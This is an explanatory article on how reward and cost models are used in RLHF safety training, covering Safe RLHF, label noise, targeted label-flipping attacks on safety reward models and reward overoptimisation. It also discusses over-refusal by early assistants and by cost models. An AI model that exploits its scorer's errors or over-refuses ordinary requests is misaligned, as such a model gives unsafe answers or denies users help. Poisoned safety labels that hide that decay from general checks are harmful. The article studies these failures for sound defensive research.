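# Reward Models in Language Model Safety Training: Costs, Errors and Alternatives

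## How a scoring model is used to make a language model safe

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number for how good the answer is. Companies that build chatbots use reward models late in training, when they turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that helps with ordinary requests and declines dangerous ones. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because the reward model is trained on people's choices between answers.

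Researchers first developed RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games, and later used it to improve machine-written summaries. In 2022, two papers extended it to general assistants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic) describes an assistant trained on separate data about helpfulness and harm.

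In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the *policy*. A *scoring model* is any separate model whose output is used as the training reward. Reward models are the classic kind. Another kind is the *judge*, a language model or classifier that developers use to grade answers even though it wasn't trained specifically to provide that policy's reward.

### From a pretrained model to preference data

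Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next word of web pages and other text. That task does not distinguish good answers from harmful ones, so if a prompt asks how to make a weapon, instructions for making it are a plausible continuation.

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to a range of prompts and the model is trained to imitate them. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors did most of the writing, and the dataset covered about 13,000 prompts. Developers keep a frozen copy of the resulting model, the *reference model*, to measure how far reinforcement learning moves the policy away from it. Bai and colleagues skipped the written answers and got their starting model by a technique closer to prompting.

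Next, people compare two or more answers to the same prompt and say which is better. The labelled pairs make up the *preference data*. The instructions on what to look for matter a great deal, and the two teams of 2022 gave their labellers different ones.

OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt (a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs). While labelling training data, they put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, so training made the model better at doing what users ask, even when they ask for offensive text. The largest InstructGPT model wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but more toxic text when the prompt asked for language as offensive as possible, with an average toxicity score of 0.40 against GPT-3's 0.285.

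Bai and colleagues collected separate data on helpfulness and harm. Crowdworkers talked with a model and chose between two answers at every turn. In about 118,000 comparisons, they chose the more helpful answer. In another 44,000, they tried to provoke the model into misbehaving, a practice called red teaming, and chose the more harmful answer, which then counted as the worse of the two.

As a side effect, red-teaming conversations grew more harmful, because each one continued from the answer the worker had picked. The data therefore held few examples of a very good reply to a dangerous request, and a flat refusal was enough for a high score. Early policies gave the same overcautious reply to anything sensitive and told users to see a therapist if they showed any displeasure. Declining requests that are safe to answer is called *over-refusal*. Bai and colleagues partly reduced it by using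 a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

### Fitting the reward model

A comparison only tells which of two answers won, while training needs a number for each answer by itself. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of people preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the difference in quality:

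$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the hidden qualities of the two answers, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. If the answers are equally good, people pick each one half the time. They pick the better answer 73% of the time if its quality is one point higher, and 88% of the time if it is two points higher.

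To build the reward model, developers take a language model and replace its last layer, which gives probabilities for the next word, with one that gives a single number. They then adjust its parameters $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the winner of a pair and $y_l$ for the loser, this amounts to minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

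If the reward model scores the winner two points above the loser, the pair adds about 0.13 to the loss. If it scores the loser two points above the winner, the pair adds about 2.13. Confident mistakes therefore get the largest corrections. The same loss can also be used to train a model on harm alone. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) fitted one model to judgments of helpfulness and a second, called a *cost model*, to judgments of harm.

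The labels limit how good the result can be. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some of these contractors' labels. The models predicted the same contractors' choices with 72.4% accuracy and other contractors' choices with 69.6% accuracy, roughly as well as one contractor predicts another. At Anthropic, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of pairs, so a reward model could predict the crowdworkers' choices well and still differ from what the company wanted.

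### Training the policy against the scores

Reinforcement learning runs in rounds. In each round, the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm adjusts the policy slightly before the next round. Training InstructGPT took about 500 rounds of 512 answers each.

The goal is a high average score, minus a charge for moving away from the reference model:

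$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's. It is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalized.

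Training includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model because the reward model's scores are only estimates. The reward model learned from answers that resembled the reference model's, and its scores are least reliable on answers unlike those. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit *overoptimisation*, which is training past the point where a rising score still means better answers.

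Most of this training uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which both 2022 teams used, raises the probability of answers that score higher than an extra network, the value function, predicts. It also limits how far one update can shift the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. GRPO therefore doesn't need a value function, which is often as large as the policy. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this reduces the number of model copies from three to two, not counting the reward model.

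### Why a separate model does the scoring

Having people score the answers is impractical because training needs so many scores. InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers to 33,000 prompts, and one training run then needed scores for 256,000 new answers. Every rerun with different settings needs a new set of scores. GRPO needs even more. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers for each question from a pool of about 144,000 questions, so a single pass through the pool would take 9.2 million scores.

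Automated scoring at this scale is cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on instruction-following prompts, using a commercial language model as the judge. Judging cost about 12 US dollars for 50 training steps. The batch sizes imply that this covered about 12,800 answers, each scored on about seven criteria, at roughly a tenth of a cent per answer.

Labelling a large batch in advance would not fully solve the problem, because the policy changes as it trains and soon writes answers unlike those in the batch. In a small test, *DeepSeekMath* compared a model trained on correct answers sampled once, at the start, with one trained on correct answers sampled from the current policy. The two did about equally well early on, but the second did clearly better later. The task was mathematics, where a rule can check the answer, but the reason, that early samples become outdated, is not specific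 to mathematics.

Another reason to collect judgments instead of more example answers is that recognising a bad answer is usually easier than writing a good one. A labeller can see that a reply gives away too much about a poison without being able to write the ideal reply. Rafailov and colleagues note that comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, and Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to help most where people have intuitions they can express but cannot turn into rules.

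Easier judgments are not necessarily reliable. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken web links, although they had been instructed that lying isn't helpful. In one test, the reward model scored a confident account of US presidential elections that contained wrong figures much higher than an honest admission of ignorance.

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, describe reward modelling as a way to automate the human judge's job, which requires the model to generalise by giving correct rewards to answers that no person labelled. They argue that nobody can guarantee this, since people give incomplete or inconsistent feedback and the reward model may generalise incorrectly even from good feedback. That seems right, and it applies to any scorer that learns from examples. A separate reward model is not strictly necessary, because Rafailov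 and colleagues' method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy directly on the preference pairs.

### Several signals and automated judges

The single reward model of 2022 has been replaced by a mixture of reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning uses signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's written specification, and liked by users. The choice of signals and their weights shapes the model's behaviour, and OpenAI concedes that each signal "has its quirks". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes a strange verbal habit of its models to one of "many small incentives".

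OpenAI has published the safety reward it used for GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) wanted to replace training that taught a model either to comply or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. One scorer gives each answer a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1, based on how well it follows the company's content policy. Another gives a helpfulness score $h$ between 0 and 1, and a refusal can earn partial credit for helpfulness if it includes an explanation and a safe alternative. The reward is the product $h \cdot s$.

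Because the scores are multiplied, a severe violation ($s = 0$) gets no reward however useful it is, whereas a weighted average would still give it some. A less safe answer can still get a higher reward if it is useful enough. For example, a borderline answer with $s = 0.5$ and $h = 0.9$ gets 0.45, while a perfectly safe refusal with $h = 0.3$ gets 0.3. Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of training. The model trained with the new method was safer on requests with both innocent and dangerous uses, and about equally safe on plainly innocent and plainly malicious ones.

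Developers now use judges at several points in the pipeline. In OpenAI's method, a judge with access to the content policy also removes unsafe examples from the fine-tuning data. Spelda and Stritecky observe that developers often replace human rankers with models to save money, so even the preference labels may come from a model.

Outside the big companies, many recent papers have a judge mark answers against a written checklist and combine the mark with other signals. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents that write research reports, gives the judge's mark half the weight and divides the rest among formatting, citations and use of the search tool. The judge may need training first. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that mid-sized models struggle with complex grading instructions, so it has several leading models mark the same answers and trains its own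 judge to reproduce their median mark. Safety work has been slower to adopt checklists. *RUBAS* (2026), which applies them to the safety of AI agents, calls that use underexplored.

### What an error in the score does to the policy

Every scorer in these examples is an estimate of what the developers want, which one can call the *true reward*. The training objective makes it possible to calculate what an error in the estimate does. Rafailov and colleagues give the derivation, which is short. For one prompt, the quantity that training maximises is an average over the policy's answers:

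$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right]$$

The right-hand side only moves the reward inside the logarithm. The expression under the policy there is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not add up to one. Dividing it by its sum over all answers, $Z(x)$, makes it one:

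$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The objective then equals $-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*] + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best possible policy is $\pi^*$. This policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$, then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

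If the scoring model overrates one answer by $e$ points and scores all the others correctly, only that answer's term changes, by a factor of $\exp(e/\beta)$. The answer's odds, meaning its probability divided by the combined probability of all the others, are therefore multiplied by exactly $\exp(e/\beta)$. Errors do damage when they favour one answer over another, because if the scoring model overrates every answer to a prompt by the same amount, the factor cancels and the policy does not change, as Rafailov and colleagues prove.

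Suppose a dangerous prompt has two possible answers, and the reference model gives the harmful one 2% of the time. The true reward is +1 for the safe answer and −1 for the harmful one. With correct scores and $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by $\exp(-2/0.5)$, or about 0.018, so the trained policy gives it about 0.04% of the time. If the scorer overrates the harmful answer by 2.5 points, the odds after training are $\exp(5)$, or about 148, times as high as with correct scores. The policy then gives the harmful answer about 5% of the time, which makes it more dangerous than before reinforcement learning. With the same error and $\beta = 0.1$, it gives the harmful answer about 75% of the time.

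| $\beta$ | Harmful answers, correct scores | Harmful answers, overrated by 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 5% |
| 0.1 | about 4 in 100 billion | 75% |

A low $\beta$ gives the best result when the scorer is right and the worst when it is wrong. At $\beta = 5$ the error has little effect, but so does the training. The effect of an error also depends on more than its size. The dangerous errors are those that make the harmful answer score higher than the safe one. If the scorer overrated the harmful answer by 1.5 points, that answer would still score half a point below the safe one, and lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.1 would reduce harmful answers from about 0.7% to about 0.01%.

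Values of $\beta$ used in practice are often lower than any in the table. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02 and *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. Bai and colleagues used 0.001 and suspected that they didn't need the penalty, since it was seldom more than a tenth of a point. Some recent work omits it, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains on mathematics with a rule that checks each answer. Without the penalty, the optimum is to give the top-scoring answer every time. That may be acceptable for arithmetic, but there is no comparable rule for checking whether an answer is harmful.

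Actual training stops well short of the optimum, so the formula shows the direction in which training pushes the policy but does not predict how far a given run will go. Bai and colleagues tested for the effect directly. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a separate reward model to each half, trained a policy against one and scored its answers with both. The two scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training scored the policy higher than the other one did, and the gap opened sooner with small reward models than with large ones. Both halves came from the same crowdworkers, so the two reward models may share mistakes that the gap would not reveal.

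## Safe RLHF: separate models for helpfulness and harm, and what they cost

A single reward model has to combine helpfulness and harm into one score. A clear, detailed answer to a dangerous question is helpful but harmful, so a labeller who can pick only one answer as better must decide how much each quality counts. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues developed at Peking University, keeps the two judgments separate, and the training algorithm sets their relative weight. The team released its data and code, which has let others build on the method and attack it.

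The policy started as Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples. Dai and colleagues chose it partly because it produced both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompt, so labellers could compare them. Three rounds of training produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

### Two rankings and a safety label

Labellers first check a question and its answer together against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime, privacy violation, self-harm and misinformation about laws or safety. The answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category. The labellers then rank three to six answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, which gives 3 to 15 pairs per prompt. For a question about how to become a serial killer, a complete and well-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness,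 while a refusal that mentions the legal risks ranks higher for harmlessness.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset that grew out of this work. It contains 333,963 question-answer pairs with safety labels, including many repeats of the same pair labelled by different people, and 361,903 comparisons for each of the two rankings. In the harmlessness ranking, a safe answer always ranks above a harmful one, so the ranking cannot contradict the safety labels.

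Labellers agreed with each other more often when Dai and colleagues asked about helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed on 69.00% of pairs for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety, compared with 61.65% when asked for one overall preference. The researchers also checked a tenth of the labels and approved at least 90% of the separate ones but less than 80% of the combined ones.

The gain may not be reliable, though. In the large BeaverTails release, agreement was 62.39% on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness, about the same as for the combined label. The batches differ, so the figures are only loosely comparable. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. Labellers agreed much more often, 81.68% of the time, on whether an answer was safe at all.

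### A cost model with a meaningful zero

Safe RLHF fits an ordinary reward model to the helpfulness ranking. The cost model needs more than a ranking, because comparisons only fix the differences between scores. Adding five points to every score, for example, leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. A ranking can therefore show that one answer is less harmful than another, but not whether either is acceptable.

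The safety label supplies the missing zero point. Dai and colleagues set $s = +1$ for a harmful answer and $s = -1$ for a harmless one, and train the cost model $C_\psi$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(C_\psi(x,y_w) - C_\psi(x,y_l)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_w\, C_\psi(x,y_w)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C_\psi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here the "winning" answer $y_w$ is the *more harmful* of the pair. The first term is the usual comparison loss. The other two push the cost of harmful answers above zero and the cost of harmless ones below it. One can also read each label as a comparison with an imaginary borderline answer whose cost is zero. After training, the sign of the cost classifies an answer as harmful or harmless, and its value ranks answers by how harmful they are.

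Ji and colleagues tested whether plain classifiers could replace the cost model. They used 14, one per harm category, and took the highest probability of harm as the cost. GPT-4 judged the resulting policy more harmless than Alpaca-7B in 64.50% of comparisons, compared with 82.57% for Safe RLHF. Averaging the 14 probabilities did even worse, so they suspect that the number of categories an answer falls into is a poor guide to how harmful it is.

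### A weight that adjusts itself

With both models trained, the goal is the highest average reward that keeps the average cost under a limit $t$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[R_\phi(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C_\psi(x,y)\big] \le t$$

Dai and colleagues first state the limit for every answer, then relax it to an average, because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee anything about every answer a policy might give. They set the limit $t$ to 0 in the first round and −3 in the later ones. A policy can meet an average limit and still give seriously harmful answers. For example, if nine in ten of its answers have a cost of −4 and the tenth is seriously harmful, with a cost of +5, its average cost is −3.1, which meets the limit of −3.

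A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a standard device for optimisation under constraints, turns the limit into a price on harm. Apart from the KL penalty and a term that preserves the policy's earlier training, the policy maximises

$$\frac{R_\phi(x,y) - \lambda\, C_\psi(x,y)}{1+\lambda}$$

At $\lambda = 1$, reward and cost count equally. At $\lambda = 4$, cost has 80% of the weight. The algorithm alternates between updating the policy and updating the price:

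$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k \big(\bar{C} - t\big)$$

where $\bar{C}$ is a running average of recent costs and $\alpha$ sets the speed. While answers cost too much on average, $\lambda$ rises and training concentrates on harm. Once the average falls below the limit, $\lambda$ shrinks and helpfulness counts for more. In the first round, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, an average cost two points over the limit raises $\lambda$ by about 2% in one update.

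Dai and colleagues compared this with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, and of 5 or more, improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness, again with GPT-4 as the judge. This is probably because the right weight changes during training. Half the starting model's answers are harmful, so cost needs a high weight early on. If the same weight is kept once harmful answers are rare, the policy can still raise its score by making safe answers even more cautious.

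These results don't rule out a fixed weight that works. In theory, a run that used the final value of $\lambda$ from the start would have the same optimum, and the seven weights tested leave gaps, for example between 2 and 5. The multiplier does avoid the search for a good fixed weight, which takes a full training run for each value tried.

The multiplier $\lambda$ responds only to the cost model's scores, which can be wrong. If the cost model underrates some kind of harmful answer, the average cost looks low, $\lambda$ falls, and training puts less weight on every kind of harm.

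### Results over three rounds

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. In Elo ratings based on human judgments, Beaver-v3 scored 364 points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. Those gaps correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of direct comparisons.

The models that produced this improvement had modest test scores:

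| Accuracy on held-out labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, which answer is more helpful | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% |
| Cost model, which answer is more harmful | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |
| Cost model, whether an answer is safe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |

Disagreement among labellers explains much of the shortfall in the models' ranking accuracy. If each labeller independently has the same chance of getting any comparison wrong, 69.00% agreement on helpfulness implies an error rate of about 19%. A perfect reward model would then match only about 81% of the helpfulness labels and, by the same calculation, about 79% of the harmlessness labels. Both models come close to these limits. The calculation doesn't hold where labellers share a mistake, because they then agree on the wrong label and the model learns it. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their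 roughly 70 labellers had similar cultural backgrounds.

The first-round safety accuracy of 95.62% looks too high when two people agree on the safety label only 81.68% of the time. Each answer appears in several pairs, so if the team split its data by pair, the test set would have included answers the model had seen in training. The later figures of around 85% are more believable, and the prompts had also become harder by then.

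The cost model misjudges one answer in seven, yet the policy trained with it gives a harmful answer one time in forty. The limit of −3 is probably part of the reason. To meet it, the policy has to give answers that the cost model rates as clearly safe, and errors should be rarer among those answers than near the boundary.

The 2.45% also depends on the prompts. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) tested a Safe RLHF policy on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests used to test safety training. Evaluators counted 86 harmful answers, or 43%. The paper promotes a rival method, but an outside safety classifier gave similar results in a related test.

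### What the method costs

Dai and colleagues hired a data firm for the labelling, which tested about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched at least 90% of an answer key. The firm's annotators earned between 7.02 and 9.09 US dollars an hour, about twice the local average or more. The researchers checked a sample of at least 10% of every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90% of the labels. They call the financial costs substantial but give no total. If each safety label took one minute, the 333,963 labels in BeaverTails would take about 5,600 hours and cost 39,000 to 51,000 dollars in wages, excluding the work of ranking pairs.

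Much of this work has to be repeated every round. By the second round, the policy already handled most of the safety prompts from public datasets, so researchers had to find new ones by attacking the latest model. Beaver-v1, for instance, would decline to name an ideal murder weapon but then discuss knives and guns. Each round also needs new answers, new labels and three training runs, one each for the reward model, the cost model and reinforcement learning, which makes nine runs over three rounds. The team also trained one more reward model and one more cost model on data from all rounds to compare the policies on a common scale.

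Reinforcement learning also requires several large models in memory at once. Dai and colleagues describe a policy, a frozen reference model, a reward model and a cost model, all with 7 billion parameters. They separately estimate how far each answer's reward and cost differ from what was expected, which implies two value functions, presumably of the same size.

A frozen model takes 2 bytes of memory per parameter at 16-bit precision. A model in training typically takes 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for the optimiser's full-precision copy of the parameter and its two running averages.

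| Model | Use | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | trained | 112 GB |
| Value function for reward | trained | 112 GB |
| Value function for cost | trained | 112 GB |
| Reference model | frozen | 14 GB |
| Reward model | frozen | 14 GB |
| Cost model | frozen | 14 GB |
| **Total** | | **378 GB** |

That is nearly five graphics processors with 80 GB each, before counting activations, the intermediate results that training has to store. By the same calculation, RLHF with a single reward model needs 252 GB, so separating harm from helpfulness adds 50%. The cost model itself accounts for only 14 GB of the increase, and its value function for the other 112 GB. An algorithm without value functions, such as GRPO, would reduce the total to 154 GB. Other methods, such as SafeDPO, drop the cost model. Users don't need this extra memory, since the finished policy runs alone in 14 GB.

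Pandit and colleagues, whose method uses a similar set of models, report 232 to 240 processor-hours for a full training cycle on four 80 GB processors. These have only 320 GB of memory in total, so the team presumably kept part of the load elsewhere or reduced memory use in some other way. Even at an assumed price of 5 dollars per processor-hour, the cycle costs about 1,200 dollars, far less than the human labour for models of this size.

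### Label errors

Labels are the first place to look for the causes of a scoring model's errors, because they cost the most and limit its accuracy. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined Anthropic's public preference dataset of 160,800 pairs and an open reward model trained on it. On 26% of the pairs, the reward model gave the higher score to the answer that the human labeller had rejected, even though it was trained on these pairs. On 8% of the pairs, an earlier version of the model had given the higher score to the answer the labeller preferred, but the trained version no longer did.

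To check whether the reward model or the human labels were wrong when the two disagreed, Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label which answers were helpful and which were harmless. Its labels did not separate the two answers in 73% of pairs. Where they did, they matched the human preference on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs that it got wrong both times. Many of the apparent errors therefore look like doubtful human labels or near-ties. The two models could also share a bias that people don't have, and Revel and colleagues found that some of GPT-4 Turbo's labels change when a different language model does the labelling. Doubtful human labels also don't explain all the errors. Rewriting the answers in a different style cut the reward model's agreement with humans by three points, and the drop came from changes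 in how positive the text sounded.

Random label errors do less harm than one might expect from their number. Suppose careful labellers would prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then scores A about 2.2 points higher. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, they still favour A 74% of the time, and its lead falls to about 1.05 points. The smaller gap weakens training, but A still scores higher. Errors that all favour the same kind of answer on one kind of question can reverse the order.

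In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of random and targeted label errors. They trained small reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons and tested them on *RewardBench* (2024), a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. Their 1-billion-parameter model scored 92.3% on safety. Reversing a random 5% of the training labels, about 5,100 pairs, barely changed the score, which was then 92.8%. Reversing only 0.5%, about 510 pairs chosen for how strongly they taught the model about safety, cut it to 83.1%. Accuracy on ordinary chat barely changed, so a developer who checked only general quality would have missed the drop in safety.

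Shi and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing the 4% of pairs that seemed to teach safety worst. The score rose to 94.2%, but this result is less impressive because removing 4% at random gave 93.0%, and random changes alone moved the score by as much as one percentage point.

The 0.5% experiment was a deliberate attack, but errors could become just as concentrated by accident, for example if a few labellers misread the guideline for one category of harm. Such errors would barely change the average agreement rate. They could still have a large effect on the policy, because Safe RLHF's settings amount to a KL coefficient of 0.05. With $\lambda = 1$, underrating an answer's cost by one point raises its combined score by 0.5, which multiplies its odds at the theoretical optimum by $\exp(0.5/0.05)$, or about 22,000.

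### Are comparisons the wrong way to train a cost model?

Pandit and colleagues argue that Safe RLHF's cost model has a more basic flaw than noisy labels. Several answers to one prompt yield many comparisons, but each answer gets only one safety label. The comparisons could therefore outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's cost above zero, the threshold for harmful, only because it is slightly less safe than another answer. In their example, one safe answer has a cost of −0.9 and a slightly worse but still safe answer has an unknown cost $c$. They calculate that with about five answers, $c$ rises to 0.1, so the model classifies the second answer as harmful.

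The calculation does not fit the loss that Dai and colleagues published, in which every comparison brings both safety labels with it. With $N$ comparisons between the two answers, the label of the second answer also counts $N$ times, and the part of the loss that depends on $c$ is

$$N\big[-\log \sigma(c + 0.9) - \log \sigma(-c)\big]$$

$N$ does not affect where the minimum lies. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma(c) = \sigma(-0.9 - c)$, so $c = -0.45$, which is on the safe side. The minimum stays on the safe side when a safe answer is compared with any answer of negative cost. If the safe answer's cost reached zero, its label would push the cost down with a force of ½, while the comparison would push it up with less than ½. The objection would apply to a loss that counted each label once and every comparison separately.

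A second example in the paper treats $y_w$ as the safer answer, although in Safe RLHF it is the more harmful one. Pandit and colleagues therefore get a loss of 12.2 for a cost model that ranks the answers correctly, and take this as a sign that training would push the model the wrong way. With $y_w$ as the more harmful answer, the loss is about 0.44.

Their measurements are harder to dismiss. On 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's own test data, they report that its cost model caught all 534 harmful answers but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones, for an accuracy of 58%. Dai and colleagues report 85% to 96%, and the two results cannot describe the same model under the same conditions. A different model version or a rescaled score could have put the zero point in the wrong place, which would produce this pattern.

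Results on *RewardBench* fit that explanation, since they depend only on the order of the scores. The first Beaver cost model ranks a refusal as less harmful than a compliant answer for 97% of dangerous requests and 100% of offensive ones. For harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, it ranks the helpful answer as less harmful than a refusal only 28% of the time. This is not exactly a mistake, because a cost model isn't supposed to reward helpfulness and a refusal is rarely harmful. But it means the cost model encourages over-refusal, which the reward model has to counteract.

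The rival method, CS-RLHF, trains its cost model on safety labels alone and replaces the adjusting multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost exceeds the limit. Pandit and colleagues tested these changes on the JailbreakBench prompts. The original method gave safe answers 57.0% of the time. The new penalty alone raised this to 67.5%, the new cost model alone to 71.0%, and both together to 91.5%. The share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 47.0% to 85.5%, so the improvement did not come from refusing everything.

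When Ji and colleagues swapped their cost model for classifiers, they found that comparisons do more good than harm. Besides using a different loss, the new cost model started from a Llama 2 chat model that already had safety training, and its 2,500 training examples deliberately included jailbreaks and harmless answers containing alarming words. The better starting model and the targeted examples may explain more of the gain than the lack of comparisons does.

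The name includes "certifiable" because of a theorem showing that, with a large enough fixed penalty, the best policy exceeds the cost limit by at most a chosen amount $\epsilon$. The proof assumes that the best permitted policy has a non-negative average reward, but the guarantee holds without that assumption if the penalty is doubled. A more serious limitation is that the theorem bounds the cost model's average score, so a policy can satisfy the guarantee while giving harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe.

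## Training harder against a flawed reward model

The longer a policy trains against a reward model, the more it exploits that model's errors. Bai and colleagues' two reward models gave diverging scores, which was a sign of this, but neither score was the true reward. Finding the point where answers start getting worse requires judging the policy's answers at many stages of many training runs, and paying people to do this costs too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges.

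### The gold and proxy setup

The large model is called the *gold* model, and the experiment treats its score as the true reward. Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. A language model wrote pairs of answers to InstructGPT's prompts, and the answer with the higher gold score was labelled the better one. The researchers made 100,000 of these comparisons, set a tenth aside for testing and trained smaller reward models, the *proxies*, on the rest. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised a policy against one proxy at a time, using only the proxy's score, and recorded both scores throughout.

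Both scores rose at first, but then the gold score levelled off and fell while the proxy score kept rising. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

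### Best-of-n sampling

The riddle answers came from *best-of-n sampling*, the simplest way to optimise against a reward model. The policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The method involves no training, and a larger $n$ means stronger optimisation.

The KL divergence from the original policy has a simple formula. Rank all possible answers by score and let $u$ be an answer's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The best of $n$ falls at $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$, since the other $n-1$ answers must all rank lower. The divergence is therefore

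$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula assumes that no two answers tie. With ties, it gives an upper bound. The KL grows slowly with the number of answers, from 1.4 for 10 answers to 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000.

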